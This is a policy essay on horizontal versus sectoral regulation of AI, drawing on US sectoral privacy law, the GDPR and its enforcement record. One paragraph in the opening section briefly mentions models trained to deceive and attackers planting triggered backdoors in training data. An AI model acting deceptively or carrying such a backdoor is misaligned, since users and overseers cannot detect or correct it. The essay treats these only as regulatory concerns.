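# Horizontal and Sector-by-Sector Regulation of Advanced AI: Evidence from Data Protection, Chemicals and Medical Products

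## What horizontal and sectoral regulation are, and why general-purpose AI strains both

Horizontal regulation applies one set of rules to a technology, substance or activity wherever people use it. For example, a horizontal data protection law binds hospitals, shops and employers alike. Sectoral regulation sets separate rules for fields such as health, finance and transport, usually with a separate regulator for each. A law on licensing medicines is sectoral. Governments that write rules for artificial intelligence have to choose between the two structures or combine them.

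Writers on AI policy often say "vertical" where others say "sectoral", but the two words differ slightly in meaning. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a vertical strategy as separate regulations for different applications or types of AI. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, which covers only models trained with very large amounts of computing power, is vertical under this description because it singles out one type of AI. But it is horizontal if laws are sorted by field of use, because its duties are the same whether a model is used in a bank or a school.

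### Three choices that the labels run together

Besides deciding how widely a rule applies, a legislature also decides whom it binds and whether one regulator or many will enforce it. For AI, the main candidates to be bound are the developer, the company that trains a model and makes it available (the "provider" in EU law), and the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work.

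These decisions do not have to match. British financial services are a single sector with three main regulators. The Bank of England oversees the stability of the whole system, the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises the soundness of individual banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority protects consumers and markets. Davies and Smakman (2024) note in *New rules?*, a study of what AI law could learn from British regulation of drugs, finance and carbon emissions, that data protection and equality law also apply across the economy. A British bank that uses AI is therefore subject to both horizontal and sectoral law.

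AI rules are just as mixed. The EU's AI Act is one broad law that relies on many regulators and standards bodies for its detail, while China regulates by application but has developers file their algorithms in one shared registry. Carnegie concluded that neither approach is fully sufficient on its own. Dorobantu's *EU and UK approaches to AI regulation* described the two approaches as converging. The EU had added sector-specific guidance to its general law, and Britain, which relied on its existing regulators, was building a central function to coordinate them.

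### One model, three users

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) contrast such models with the task-specific systems that earlier AI policy focused on. For example, a lender might train a task-specific system on past loans only to predict who will default. Developers train a general-purpose model mostly by having it predict missing pieces of a huge body of text or images. This gives the model broad abilities that others can later adapt to particular tasks.

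A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available. Since nobody can measure capability reliably enough for a statute, laws usually set thresholds based on the number of computing operations used in training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the two best-known thresholds, 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked. Computing power is a practical measure because, as Caputo (2025) explains, regulators can track which companies are assembling it, and for some years it roughly predicted what the resulting model could do.

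Suppose a bank uses a frontier model to screen loan applications, a hospital uses the same model to draft discharge summaries, and a criminal uses it to write hacking software. A financial regulator can examine the bank's lending, and a health regulator can examine the hospital's care. No regulator supervises the criminal, and the police usually get involved after the damage is done. None of these authorities ordinarily oversees the model's developer.

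Yet training largely determined some of the model's important traits, such as how well it writes attack code, before any of the three customers used it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that every system built on a model inherits the capabilities set in training, and that no single application reveals them. Their example is whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children, which depends on its training data and safety tuning.

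Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, extend the point from a model's abilities to its dispositions. If a model tends to deceive people, that tendency will have been "baked into the model during training", and its users will mostly be unable to detect it. An attacker could also plant messages in the training data that make the model malfunction when a later event triggers them, and the hospital will not find these by auditing its own discharge summaries.

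Other properties arise only in use. Whether the bank's lending discriminates depends on the instructions it gives the model, the applicants' data and what loan officers do with the output. Wang and colleagues stress that fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and prompting can make one model behave very differently on what looks like the same task. Tests of the model on its own are therefore a poor guide to how it will perform at the bank.

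A model's capability can depend on how it is used as well as how it was trained. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better on many tasks when it had more computing time to work on a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in a vetoed California bill. Some risks come from the developer's conduct rather than from the model or its use. A developer may guard a dangerous algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. For these reasons, Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep a horizontal rule but change its trigger, attaching duties to large developers as companies, for instance to any that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

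General-purpose AI strains sectoral regulation because the sector regulator sees how a model is used but little of how it was trained. It strains horizontal regulation because the risks differ from one use to another. A tool that writes children's stories may produce material unsuitable for their age, a coding assistant may introduce security holes, and a lending tool may discriminate. Wang and colleagues argue that a rule meant to cover all of these has to drop the details that make each one worrying. Such rules are left with technical features such as model size, and are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

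Responsibility is also harder to assign. Courts generally limit liability to harm that a company could have foreseen, and they don't hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone. A developer of a general-purpose model can similarly argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. Once the bank has fine-tuned the model, nobody can neatly separate the developer's contribution to a bad decision from the bank's.

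### The case for each structure

The usual argument for a horizontal law is consistency, which gives companies a fixed set of requirements to plan around. The risks of AI vary by field, but Carnegie observes that themes like transparency and robustness recur, so a government short of experts can concentrate them on those themes. A general law also covers fields whose own regulator is too stretched to consider AI. Carnegie attaches two conditions: the legislature must be able to amend the law as the technology changes, and the bodies that write the detailed standards must resist capture by industry.

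Supporters of sectoral regulation argue that specialist regulators know their field and can fit rules to it. A medical regulator can write a rule for one kind of harm without making it work for mortgages too. The UK Government took this approach in its 2023 white paper on AI, where it said its framework would focus on the context of deployment and would not target specific technologies. However, agencies duplicate each other's work when they don't coordinate, and those without money or technical staff may be too weak to control the companies they supervise.

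Glauner (2022), in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, went further and argued that a horizontal AI law was unnecessary. Glauner first made the argument in evidence to German and French parliamentary committees in May 2021. It held that existing law already deals with safety-critical uses in healthcare, aviation and nuclear power, largely regardless of whether they rely on hardware or software. Glauner also argued that AI is usually a small part of a larger system, and that a separate law for that part would cause disputes over who is responsible. In fields such as automated lending, it could impose double or contradictory requirements. The draft also defined AI so loosely that it would have covered software that computes an average. Glauner wanted new law only for novel uses that existing rules miss.

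This argument works well for a scanner that contains an image classifier, because the medical regulator examines the whole device, including the classifier. It is weaker when the component is a frontier model, because the model is no longer a small part and the product's regulator can't see what training put into it. In the criminal's case, the model isn't part of a regulated product at all.

More recent advocates of regulating uses accept some rules on the technology itself. Wang and colleagues still want most rules to follow applications and consequences, but they accept rules based on a model's technical properties when regulating uses is impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. They treat catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, as a reason to act before the harm occurs. *From Turing to Tomorrow*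 (2025), on British policy, likewise recommends tailored rules for frontier systems to complement rules on uses. The remaining dispute is mostly over how many exceptions to allow and what should trigger them.

Regulating uses of AI can burden more companies than regulating its developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect access to jobs or to services such as banking. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that, on Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer who merely posted a vacancy on social media might have had to write both. A rule confined to frontier developers would burden perhaps five to ten American companies.

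### Three kinds of gap

A **coverage gap** is a harm, actor or activity that no rule covers. If a country's AI rules apply only to deployers in regulated sectors, they don't cover developers, or any business in a sector without a regulator. Davies and Smakman found in 2024 that in most sectors, British law had few requirements or incentives for developers and deployers to make sure their systems were safe before use.

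An **enforcement gap** exists where a rule applies but the regulator lacks the power, information, staff or will to enforce it. Britain risked creating this gap when it asked existing regulators to apply new AI principles without giving them new legal powers. A horizontal law with a small enforcement budget also risks creating one.

An **aggregation gap** is a risk that shows up only when someone combines evidence from several sectors or companies, and no body has the job of combining it. Suppose a flaw in the shared model makes it misread certain dates. The bank's regulator hears of a few odd loan refusals, and the hospital's regulator hears of a few wrong discharge instructions. Each case looks like a local mistake. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, described roughly this situation in Britain, where some regulators would collect some reports but the responsible department had no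 central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents.

A horizontal law can still leave the aggregation gap open. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's Senate Bill 53 with the EU's AI Act that found no mechanism for adding up related incidents when each one alone falls below the reporting threshold. A sectoral system can close such a gap within its own field if someone is made responsible for doing so, as happened in finance. Britain rebuilt its financial regulation after the crisis of 2007–8, and the Bank of England now looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole, including ones that build up across many firms.

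### What to ask of each regime, and how far to trust the answers

A privacy statute and a drug licence have little in common on the surface. Five questions make them comparable:

1. Whom and what did the rules cover?
2. Who had to prove what? The burden of proof may lie on the company, which must show that its product is safe, or on the regulator, which must show that it is dangerous.
3. What could the regulator see? It may receive test data as a matter of course, or learn of a problem from the newspapers.
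4. What did the regulator actually do with its powers?
5. Which harms escaped, and through which of the three gaps?

The answers won't isolate the effect of breadth, because regimes that differ in breadth always differ in other ways too. The history of communications shows how a factor unrelated to breadth can shape a regime's design. Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, compare radio with the telephone. Marconi demonstrated radio in 1896, and by 1906 governments were holding an international conference on regulating it. Bell patented the telephone in 1876, but the United States didn't regulate it until 1910. Black and Murray attribute the difference to scarcity, since radio stations had to share a limited spectrum while anyone could string more copper wire. They find that when governments today require approval before sale, as with medicines, the reason is mostly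 safety. A legislature can include or omit that requirement in either a horizontal or a sectoral law.

Funding and politics also affect regulatory outcomes. Davies and Smakman report that monitoring of products already on the market has worked poorly in some sectors, and that better resourcing can help. A sound regulatory structure could easily look like a bad one because the regulator is underfunded. Black and Murray describe Western governments holding back from regulating the early internet because none wanted to be seen to go first, a reason that had little to do with whether the eventual rules would be broad or narrow.

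The three main precedents for AI have this problem to different degrees. American and European privacy law differ most clearly in structure, so comparing them comes closest to testing its effect. The main American and European chemicals laws differ more in the burden of proof than in structure. Both the United States and Europe regulate medical products by sector. Drug regulators get much of their strength from being able to refuse a product until the company produces trial evidence, and we can't tell from their record how a horizontal law with the same power would have done.

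## Privacy law written sector by sector: the United States

The United States has no general federal law on personal data. Congress has passed separate statutes for particular kinds of business and record, so how well a fact about someone is protected depends mostly on who holds it. *Full of Holes* (Fitzgerald and Bernstein, 2023), a survey for the advocacy group EPIC, lists fifteen federal statutes that bear on privacy. One, from 1988, protects the rental records of "prerecorded video cassette tapes". Five others matter most here.

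| Law | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (1970) | Credit reporting agencies | Keep files accurate and secure, and release them only for purposes such as judging an application for credit, insurance or a job |
| Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, or FERPA (1974) | Schools and universities that receive Department of Education money | Get written consent from the student, or from a minor's parents, before disclosing education records |
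| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, or HIPAA (1996) | Most doctors and hospitals, health insurers, claims clearinghouses and their contractors | Get the patient's permission before using health information for anything beyond treatment, payment and a limited set of other purposes |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA (1998) | Online services that are aimed at children or know they are collecting a child's data | Get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting data from a child under 13 |
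| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (1999) | Financial institutions | Tell customers how they use data, and let them opt out of disclosure to companies outside the corporate group |

A privacy law written for one field, as HIPAA is for health care, can fit its rules to that field's work. As Nissenbaum, Strandburg and Viljoen explain in *The Great Regulatory Dodge* (2023), a hospital can send a patient's records to a specialist without a consent form, because treatment depends on sharing them. The same hospital generally can't sell those records or use them for advertising unless the patient signs a detailed authorization, and it can't withhold treatment from a patient who refuses. A bank, by contrast, may pass customers' data to outside companies unless the customers object.

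### One diagnosis, four holders

Suppose a hospital diagnoses a sixteen-year-old girl with epilepsy. HIPAA governs the hospital's record. The hospital may share it with her insurer, but needs written permission before helping a drug company advertise to her. The Department of Health and Human Services can investigate if the hospital breaks these rules.

What a student tells the nurse at her school clinic may be covered by FERPA, HIPAA or neither. If the school runs the clinic and keeps the nurse's note with the student's other records, FERPA ordinarily applies, and the school needs her parents' written consent for most disclosures. If an outside hospital runs the clinic and bills insurers electronically, the clinic fits HIPAA's definition of a provider. A private school that takes no money from the Department of Education is outside FERPA, and if its nurse bills nobody, it is probably outside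 HIPAA too.

She also enters the diagnosis in a phone app that logs seizures. HIPAA may apply if her doctor or insurer supplied the app. If she downloaded it herself, the main federal protection is the Federal Trade Commission's general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, along with a rule on notifying users of breaches. COPPA would require her parents' consent if she were twelve and the app knew it. *Focusing Privacy Law* (Ohm, 2025) cites a warning from the health department that information people enter in such apps may end up with a data broker, a company that trades in personal information.

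The broker, too, is subject mainly to general consumer protection law. If it sells reports that insurers or employers use to judge applicants, the Fair Credit Reporting Act restricts who may buy them. That Act doesn't ordinarily cover a marketing list of teenagers with epilepsy.

So the diagnosis loses protection as it moves away from the hospital, though it is no less sensitive. Lisa Bari, a former federal health official, told Healthcare Dive that the agencies responsible for the different holders don't consistently coordinate and that gaps in enforcement easily arise between them.

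### Two regulatory dodges

Nissenbaum and colleagues call it a "regulatory dodge" when a company uses gaps in the law, together with its technology and corporate structure, to get around the letter or spirit of a sectoral privacy rule. Some companies plan this, while others start a kind of business that the rule's drafters didn't foresee.

In a **scoping dodge**, a company does much the same thing as the businesses a law regulates but falls outside the law's definition of them. HIPAA leaves room for this because Congress wanted to make electronic health records easier to use and move between organisations. Its privacy rule therefore covers a provider only if the provider sends health information electronically in connection with certain financial or administrative transactions, such as insurance claims. That definition covers the vast majority of doctors and hospitals. A fertility app arguably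 provides health care, but it generally doesn't take part in those transactions, so HIPAA doesn't cover it.

Users of period-tracking apps record intimate data, including their cycles, pregnancy tests, moods and sex drive. Flo, one of the largest of these apps, has claimed more than 250 million users. In 2021 it settled allegations that it had promised to keep health data private and then shared it with outside companies, including the analytics services of Facebook and Google. The possible harm grew after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, because prosecutors in some states could use such records as evidence. Online learning companies similarly avoid FERPA, which binds only institutions that receive Department of Education funds.

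In an **exception dodge**, the law covers a company, but the company's main activity falls under an exception. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act defines financial institutions by what they do, so the act covers payment apps such as Venmo and Google Pay, as well as universities, because they administer federal student loans. However, its duties to give notice and an opt-out apply only when data leaves the corporate group.

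This exception made sense in 1999, when Congress was allowing banks, insurers and investment firms to merge and saw little reason to require a notice each time one part of a bank shared data with another. A technology company's affiliates can be in far more varied businesses. Google bought the advertising company DoubleClick for $3.1 billion in 2007, and Nissenbaum and colleagues found that Google Pay could share payment data with it and with Google's other affiliates. If DoubleClick had stayed independent, customers would have had the right to be notified and a chance to refuse. The exception therefore gives companies another reason to merge, though Nissenbaum and colleagues don't claim it is the main one.

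Companies can avoid both HIPAA and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act through gaps in coverage, but legislators would have to close those gaps differently. HIPAA needs a wider definition of who must comply. Gramm-Leach-Bliley already defines this widely, but its exception for data sharing needs to depend on what the recipient does with the data instead of who owns the recipient.

### The Federal Trade Commission and GoodRx

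American privacy law isn't purely sectoral because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices across most of the economy. The FTC has applied Section 5 to companies that the privacy statutes don't cover. Most of these cases rest on deception, meaning that a company broke a promise in its own privacy policy, so it is hard to bring a case against a company that promises little.

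GoodRx, which offers prescription discounts and online medical appointments, had pledged never to pass users' personal or health details to advertisers or anyone else outside the company, according to EPIC's *FTC Fines GoodRx $1.5 Million for Unauthorized Disclosure of Health Information* (2023). MediaPost's *GoodRx Fined For Allegedly Sharing Consumer Data With Ad Platforms* quotes the government's complaint, which alleges that in August 2019 GoodRx compiled lists of users who had bought particular medicines, uploaded their email addresses and phone numbers to Facebook to find their profiles, labelled them by medicine, and then showed them health advertisements.

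Consumer Reports, a non-profit consumer organisation, revealed in 2020 that GoodRx was sharing prescription information with more than 20 companies. The FTC had not found this out through routine supervision. The government brought its case in February 2023, three and a half years after the Facebook campaign. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising.

The FTC alleged that GoodRx had broken its promises, and also that using health data for advertising without consent was unfair in itself. WilmerHale's *FTC Brings First-of-Its-Kind Enforcement Action Against GoodRx* (2023) pointed out that, on this theory, a company could break the law even if its privacy policy disclosed the practice. Because GoodRx settled, no court ruled on the point.

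Fitzgerald and Bernstein explain that the FTC has limited power to penalise a first offence against data protection, and that the procedures for defining unfair practices in advance are unnecessarily onerous. According to the FTC, GoodRx paid its civil penalty for violating a separate rule, the Health Breach Notification Rule, which the agency had never enforced before. The FTC issued the rule in 2009 for online health records outside HIPAA, requiring companies to tell users about breaches. In 2021 the agency announced that a "breach" included a company's own unauthorised sharing. Commissioner Noah Phillips, who dissented, called this a "Rube Goldberg interpretation". The FTC amended the rule in 2024 to strengthen the legal basis for its reading, but the rule still mostly requires notice and consent and doesn't set limits on use as detailed as HIPAA's.

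Staffing also limits enforcement. Ohm cites a 2023 report that the FTC's privacy division had only 40 to 45 employees, for an economy in which nearly every company holds personal data. Enforcement also changes with the administration. Healthcare Dive reports that the Trump administration has enforced the rules on consumer health data less aggressively, and that the government has also stepped back from enforcing HIPAA. People now type their symptoms into chatbots such as ChatGPT, which HIPAA doesn't ordinarily cover. Even where the FTC's general power covers data that the sector laws miss, enforcement is therefore limited.

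### Twenty-three state laws, or twenty-four

Congress has not passed a comprehensive privacy law, so states have been passing their own. California passed the first broad consumer privacy law in 2018. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) counted 23 states with comprehensive laws in November 2026, including Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont, which all enacted theirs that year. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, had already counted 24 in June. Florida probably explains the difference, since Codamail's *US State Privacy Laws* (2026) notes that some tallies leave it out because its law has a revenue threshold of more than $1 billion.

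The four newest laws aren't yet in force. According to *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, Louisiana's and Oklahoma's take effect on 1 January 2027 and Alabama's on 1 May 2027. Vermont's takes effect in 2028.

These state laws are broad, but they largely exclude the sectors that federal law already regulates. All of them exempt data that HIPAA, FERPA or Gramm-Leach-Bliley covers (Solove 2026, *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*). Most also aim to exempt small businesses, and many exempt non-profits and universities. In the epilepsy example, a state law may give the teenager new rights against the app and the broker, but it adds little against the hospital. The exemptions also preserve the exception dodge, because data under Gramm-Leach-Bliley is exempt from the state law even when the federal law lets a payment app share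 it freely within its corporate group.

An exemption written for one sector can cover activity unrelated to that sector. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which protects identifiers such as fingerprints and face scans, exempts financial institutions subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Universities count as financial institutions because of their student lending. DePaul University used the exemption to defeat a lawsuit over software that monitored students during remote exams, even though the complaint had nothing to do with student loans.

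Some states have dealt with the health gap directly. Connecticut, Maryland, Nevada and Washington have passed laws on consumer health data, and California extended its medical confidentiality law to many health apps.

Congress has tried several times to pass a general privacy law. In 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never became law. It would have limited companies to collecting the data they reasonably needed to provide a product or service. A second bipartisan attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act, failed in the summer of 2024. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican, introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026, and members split along party lines at a subcommittee hearing in June.

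The main dispute is over preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws on the same subject. Republicans at the hearing wanted one national standard, while Democrats objected to overriding stronger state protections. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that opposition from lawmakers in California and other states also helped defeat some of the earlier bills. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, told Quinlan in September that the chance of a law passing by the end of the year was "vanishingly small".

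### Doubts about a single general law

Nissenbaum and colleagues doubt that it would work for Congress to replace the sectoral laws with one general law. A single rule for all data is likely to be too loose in some settings and too strict in others. California's general law, which lets companies sell most personal data until the consumer opts out, is much weaker than HIPAA. A rule that required explicit consent for every use of health data would obstruct ordinary treatment. Legislatures that pass general laws therefore end up writing exceptions for particular sectors, as California did and as the EU did in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

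General laws can also have loopholes of their own. California's privacy law covers only businesses above certain thresholds, so a small company with very invasive practices may escape it. Because a general law affects every industry, they all lobby over it, and legislators may settle for rules weak enough for all of them to tolerate.

These are good reasons to doubt that one set of detailed rules can suit every field, but weaker reasons to keep the present gaps. Nissenbaum and colleagues find that California and the EU both avoid the loophole in HIPAA's scope, California by widening its medical privacy law and the EU by setting a strict default for sensitive data. They favor a general law that would require data to flow in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. Regulators would write more specific rules for sectors such as health.

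Ohm is more sceptical of general laws and also rejects sectoral ones. Watches, phones and data brokers now all handle health information, so rules for "the health industry" miss much of what matters. Ohm proposes two alternatives:

- A **sensitivity-focused law** protects one kind of information whoever holds it. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 applies to consumer health data generally, and the Illinois biometric law is another example.
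- A **use-focused law** restricts a risky use whatever data goes into it. Ohm's example is Colorado's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act, which as enacted required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

Ohm argues in part that regulation turns into self-regulation when Congress writes a general standard. Congress leaves the details to an agency, which has few staff and sees little of what companies do, so the agency leaves them to the companies. The Supreme Court made this worse in 2024, when it ended the doctrine that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A narrow law lets Congress settle the details itself and leaves the agency free to enforce them.

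The rest of the argument is about politics. The Obama administration weakened its proposed privacy bill of rights to win over business. Civil society groups then withdrew their support, and the proposal failed. Ohm expects a bill on one kind of data, such as reproductive health data, to attract fewer corporate lobbyists and more people who know the subject.

Solove and Ohm disagree about which kind of focused law is better. In earlier work, Solove argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses, because the category of sensitive data can grow until it includes nearly everything. Ohm replies that Solove mostly objects to the heavy duties that the GDPR attaches to sensitive data, and that a legislature could protect the same data with lighter ones.

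Ohm's proposals are narrow in subject, but they aren't sectoral in the sense used here. Washington's law binds apps and brokers alike, which makes it a horizontal rule about one kind of data. Ohm also wants Congress to pass the 2022 bill "without hesitation", provided it leaves states free to pass focused laws of their own. The bill would set a minimum for focused laws to build on. Ohm's disagreement with Nissenbaum and colleagues is mostly about where to put the detail, since both want protection that follows the data across industries.

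*Privacy on the Ground* (2015) offers the best evidence that American companies protected privacy better than their patchy statutes would suggest. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers in the United States, Germany, Britain, France and Spain, and found the strongest internal practices in the United States and Germany, where privacy officers tended to have real influence over business decisions. Companies in France and Spain focused more on complying with formal requirements. Germany, France and Spain all had general data protection laws and the United States didn't, so the breadth of the law can't explain the pattern. Bamberger and Mulligan gave much of the credit to open-ended legal duties, such as the FTC's ban on unfairness, which forced companies to work out for themselves what regulators and customers would accept.

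This is a serious point in favour of the American system, but the evidence for it is limited. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out officers regarded as leaders in the field, who may not be typical, and an officer's account of a company's procedures doesn't measure what happens to its customers' data. Ohm cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that some privacy professionals recast the law as a matter of efficiency and corporate risk. The interviews also predate the GDPR, which replaced the European laws these officers were working under.

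## One data protection law for all sectors: the GDPR

American privacy statutes don't cover the seizure app or the data broker because neither belongs to an industry that Congress listed. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts duties on anyone who processes personal data in any industry, including ministries and charities. The EU passed it in April 2016, and regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018. It replaced a 1995 directive that was also a general law, but regulators had enforced some of the older rules so little that companies could ignore them.

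The GDPR defines its terms broadly, according to *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023). "Personal data" means all data relating to a person, including an online identifier, such as a cookie, that never reveals a name. "Processing" includes collecting, storing, analysing and sharing such data. The law also applies to a Canadian online shop that ships to customers in the EU.

If the teenager with epilepsy lived in Lyon, the same law would bind her hospital, her school, the app and the broker. All four would hold data about her health, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most personal data, as it does data on religion, sexual orientation and some other matters. The hospital could use her data to treat her without asking for her consent, because the law has a separate ground for medical care. The app would ordinarily need her explicit consent, and the broker would struggle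 to find any legal ground for holding the data. The rules differ between these settings, but the GDPR still protects her diagnosis after it leaves the hospital.

### What an organisation has to do

An organisation needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. The GDPR offers six:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest
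- the organisation's own "legitimate interest", if the person's rights don't outweigh it

An online shop can rely on the contract to use a customer's address for delivery. Legitimate interest is the most flexible legal basis, and companies have often applied it too broadly. Consent has to be an active choice, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count. People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

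Whatever the basis, the organisation must tell people what it is doing with their data and collect no more than it needs. People can ask to see their data, correct it, delete it or move it to another company, and they can object to decisions a machine makes about them. If data leaks, the organisation normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator.

The organisation must also carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. In the assessment, it describes the planned processing, judges the risks to those people and sets out how it will reduce them. The organisation writes the assessment itself and has to consult the regulator only if a high risk would remain after its precautions.

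The GDPR therefore splits the burden of proof. An organisation must be able to show that it complies, but in most cases it can start processing personal data without anyone's permission. Regulators see little of what happens inside companies, and Johnson notes that data breaches help them choose whom to investigate. The maximum penalties are high to make up for the low chance of being caught. A regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, and up to half that for less serious violations. People can also sue for compensation.

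### One lead authority for each company

Each EU country has its own data protection authority. Without a rule for sharing cases, a company with users in all 27 countries could face 27 investigations of the same conduct. Under the "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment leads the investigation and circulates a draft decision. The other authorities can object to the draft. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute.

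Many of the largest American technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads most of the biggest cases. Johnson points out that the rule gives companies a reason to base themselves wherever they expect the regulator to be weak. Some authorities have avoided the rule by using other laws. France, for example, fined Google and Meta under its national privacy rules, although both companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

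### Seven billion euros in fines, or six

The law firms DLA Piper and CMS publish different totals for GDPR fines. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) reports €7.1 billion up to 10 January 2026, while CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026) reports 2,685 fines worth €6.11 billion up to 1 March. Most of the difference is probably a €746 million fine that Luxembourg imposed on Amazon in 2021. DLA Piper includes it, but it is missing from CMS's list of the ten largest fines. A court annulled the fine on 12 March 2026.

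DLA Piper attributes €4.04 billion of its total to Ireland. On CMS's list, Ireland imposed nine of the ten largest fines. Those nine add up to about €3.9 billion, nearly two thirds of the value of all the fines CMS counted, and €2.7 billion of that €3.9 billion was imposed on Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp. Spain has published 1,048 fines, far more than any other country, but its average fine is small.

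These totals overstate how strict Ireland is compared with other European regulators. The largest fine so far was €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Ireland's draft decision had proposed no fine, but other authorities objected and the EDPB sided with them. In that case the system worked as intended, because authorities elsewhere could correct a lenient lead authority.

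The EDPB issued no binding decision on a dispute between national authorities in 2024 or 2025. It reports that in 2025 authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases and began 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, of which 572 led to final decisions. *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, gives 350 cases and 982 procedures for 2024. The EDPB takes the lack of binding decisions as a sign that national authorities increasingly agree, but it could also mean that they have become less willing to object.

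Large cases can take many years. Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, opened an investigation of Amazon in 2019 after a complaint in France (Paperjam, *€746m fine*). In the summer of 2021 it decided that Amazon had no valid legal basis for the way it used personal data to target advertising, and fined the company. A tribunal upheld the decision in March 2025. A year later a higher court agreed with almost all of the CNPD's analysis but annulled the fine because of a ruling the EU's Court of Justice had made in the meantime. The CNPD now has to consider whether Amazon was negligent before it can impose a penalty (CNPD, 2026).

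After seven years, Amazon has no fine to pay, but it has changed its advertising practices to comply with the CNPD's order. The total amount of fines is a poor measure of what enforcement achieves because it includes penalties that courts later cancel and leaves out changes like this one.

In late 2025 the EU adopted a separate regulation to speed up cross-border cases. From April 2027 a lead authority will generally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. The regulation also gives complainants and companies the same rights to be heard in every country. It would have done little to shorten the Amazon case, in which the authority took about two years and the courts nearly five.

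### What economists have measured

Johnson's review covers the economic research up to June 2023, much of which was still in working papers. Most of the studies found that the GDPR hurt companies, and many found that it hurt small ones more.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. They also surveyed German developers and used a model of demand to estimate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third. The exit and entry figures compare the store before and after the law, without a control group of unaffected apps, so they would also include the effects of anything else that hit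 app makers around May 2018. Some apps may also have left because their developers couldn't justify how they used people's data, and the law was partly intended to have that effect.

Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals for technology start-ups in the EU and the United States. They measured how the number of EU deals changed after May 2018 and subtracted the US change over the same period. On this measure, EU deals fell by 26%. The drop was largest for young companies, those that worked with data and those that sold to consumers, which are the companies a privacy law should affect most. But the 26% overstates Europe's loss if the GDPR led some investors to switch from European start-ups to American ones, because that would have raised the US figures.

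A third study, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, examined the outside software vendors that websites use to measure traffic or show advertisements. They scanned more than 27,000 websites as a French visitor would see them. Soon after the GDPR took effect, sites had cut the number of vendors they used by 15%. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Having to justify each transfer of data seems to lead sites to keep Google and drop smaller vendors.

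Within months, however, the number of vendors had returned to its earlier level. Regulators repeatedly complained that websites were loading trackers before visitors had agreed to them, but didn't fine the industry until the end of 2020. Johnson doesn't attribute the rebound to the GDPR alone, because the industry was growing anyway and few sites complied fully.

#### Why the numbers are uncertain

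Johnson gives several reasons for caution. The law took effect across Europe on one day, so economists have to compare Europe with other places, where the GDPR also changed behaviour. Many international companies applied their new privacy practices to all their customers because running two systems would cost more.

Compliance also varied a great deal. In one survey, most companies admitted they weren't ready when the deadline came. Several studies found stronger effects in countries whose regulators had a reputation for strictness, such as Germany and Sweden. A small effect may therefore be the result of weak enforcement, in which case it is little evidence of what the rules would do if companies followed them.

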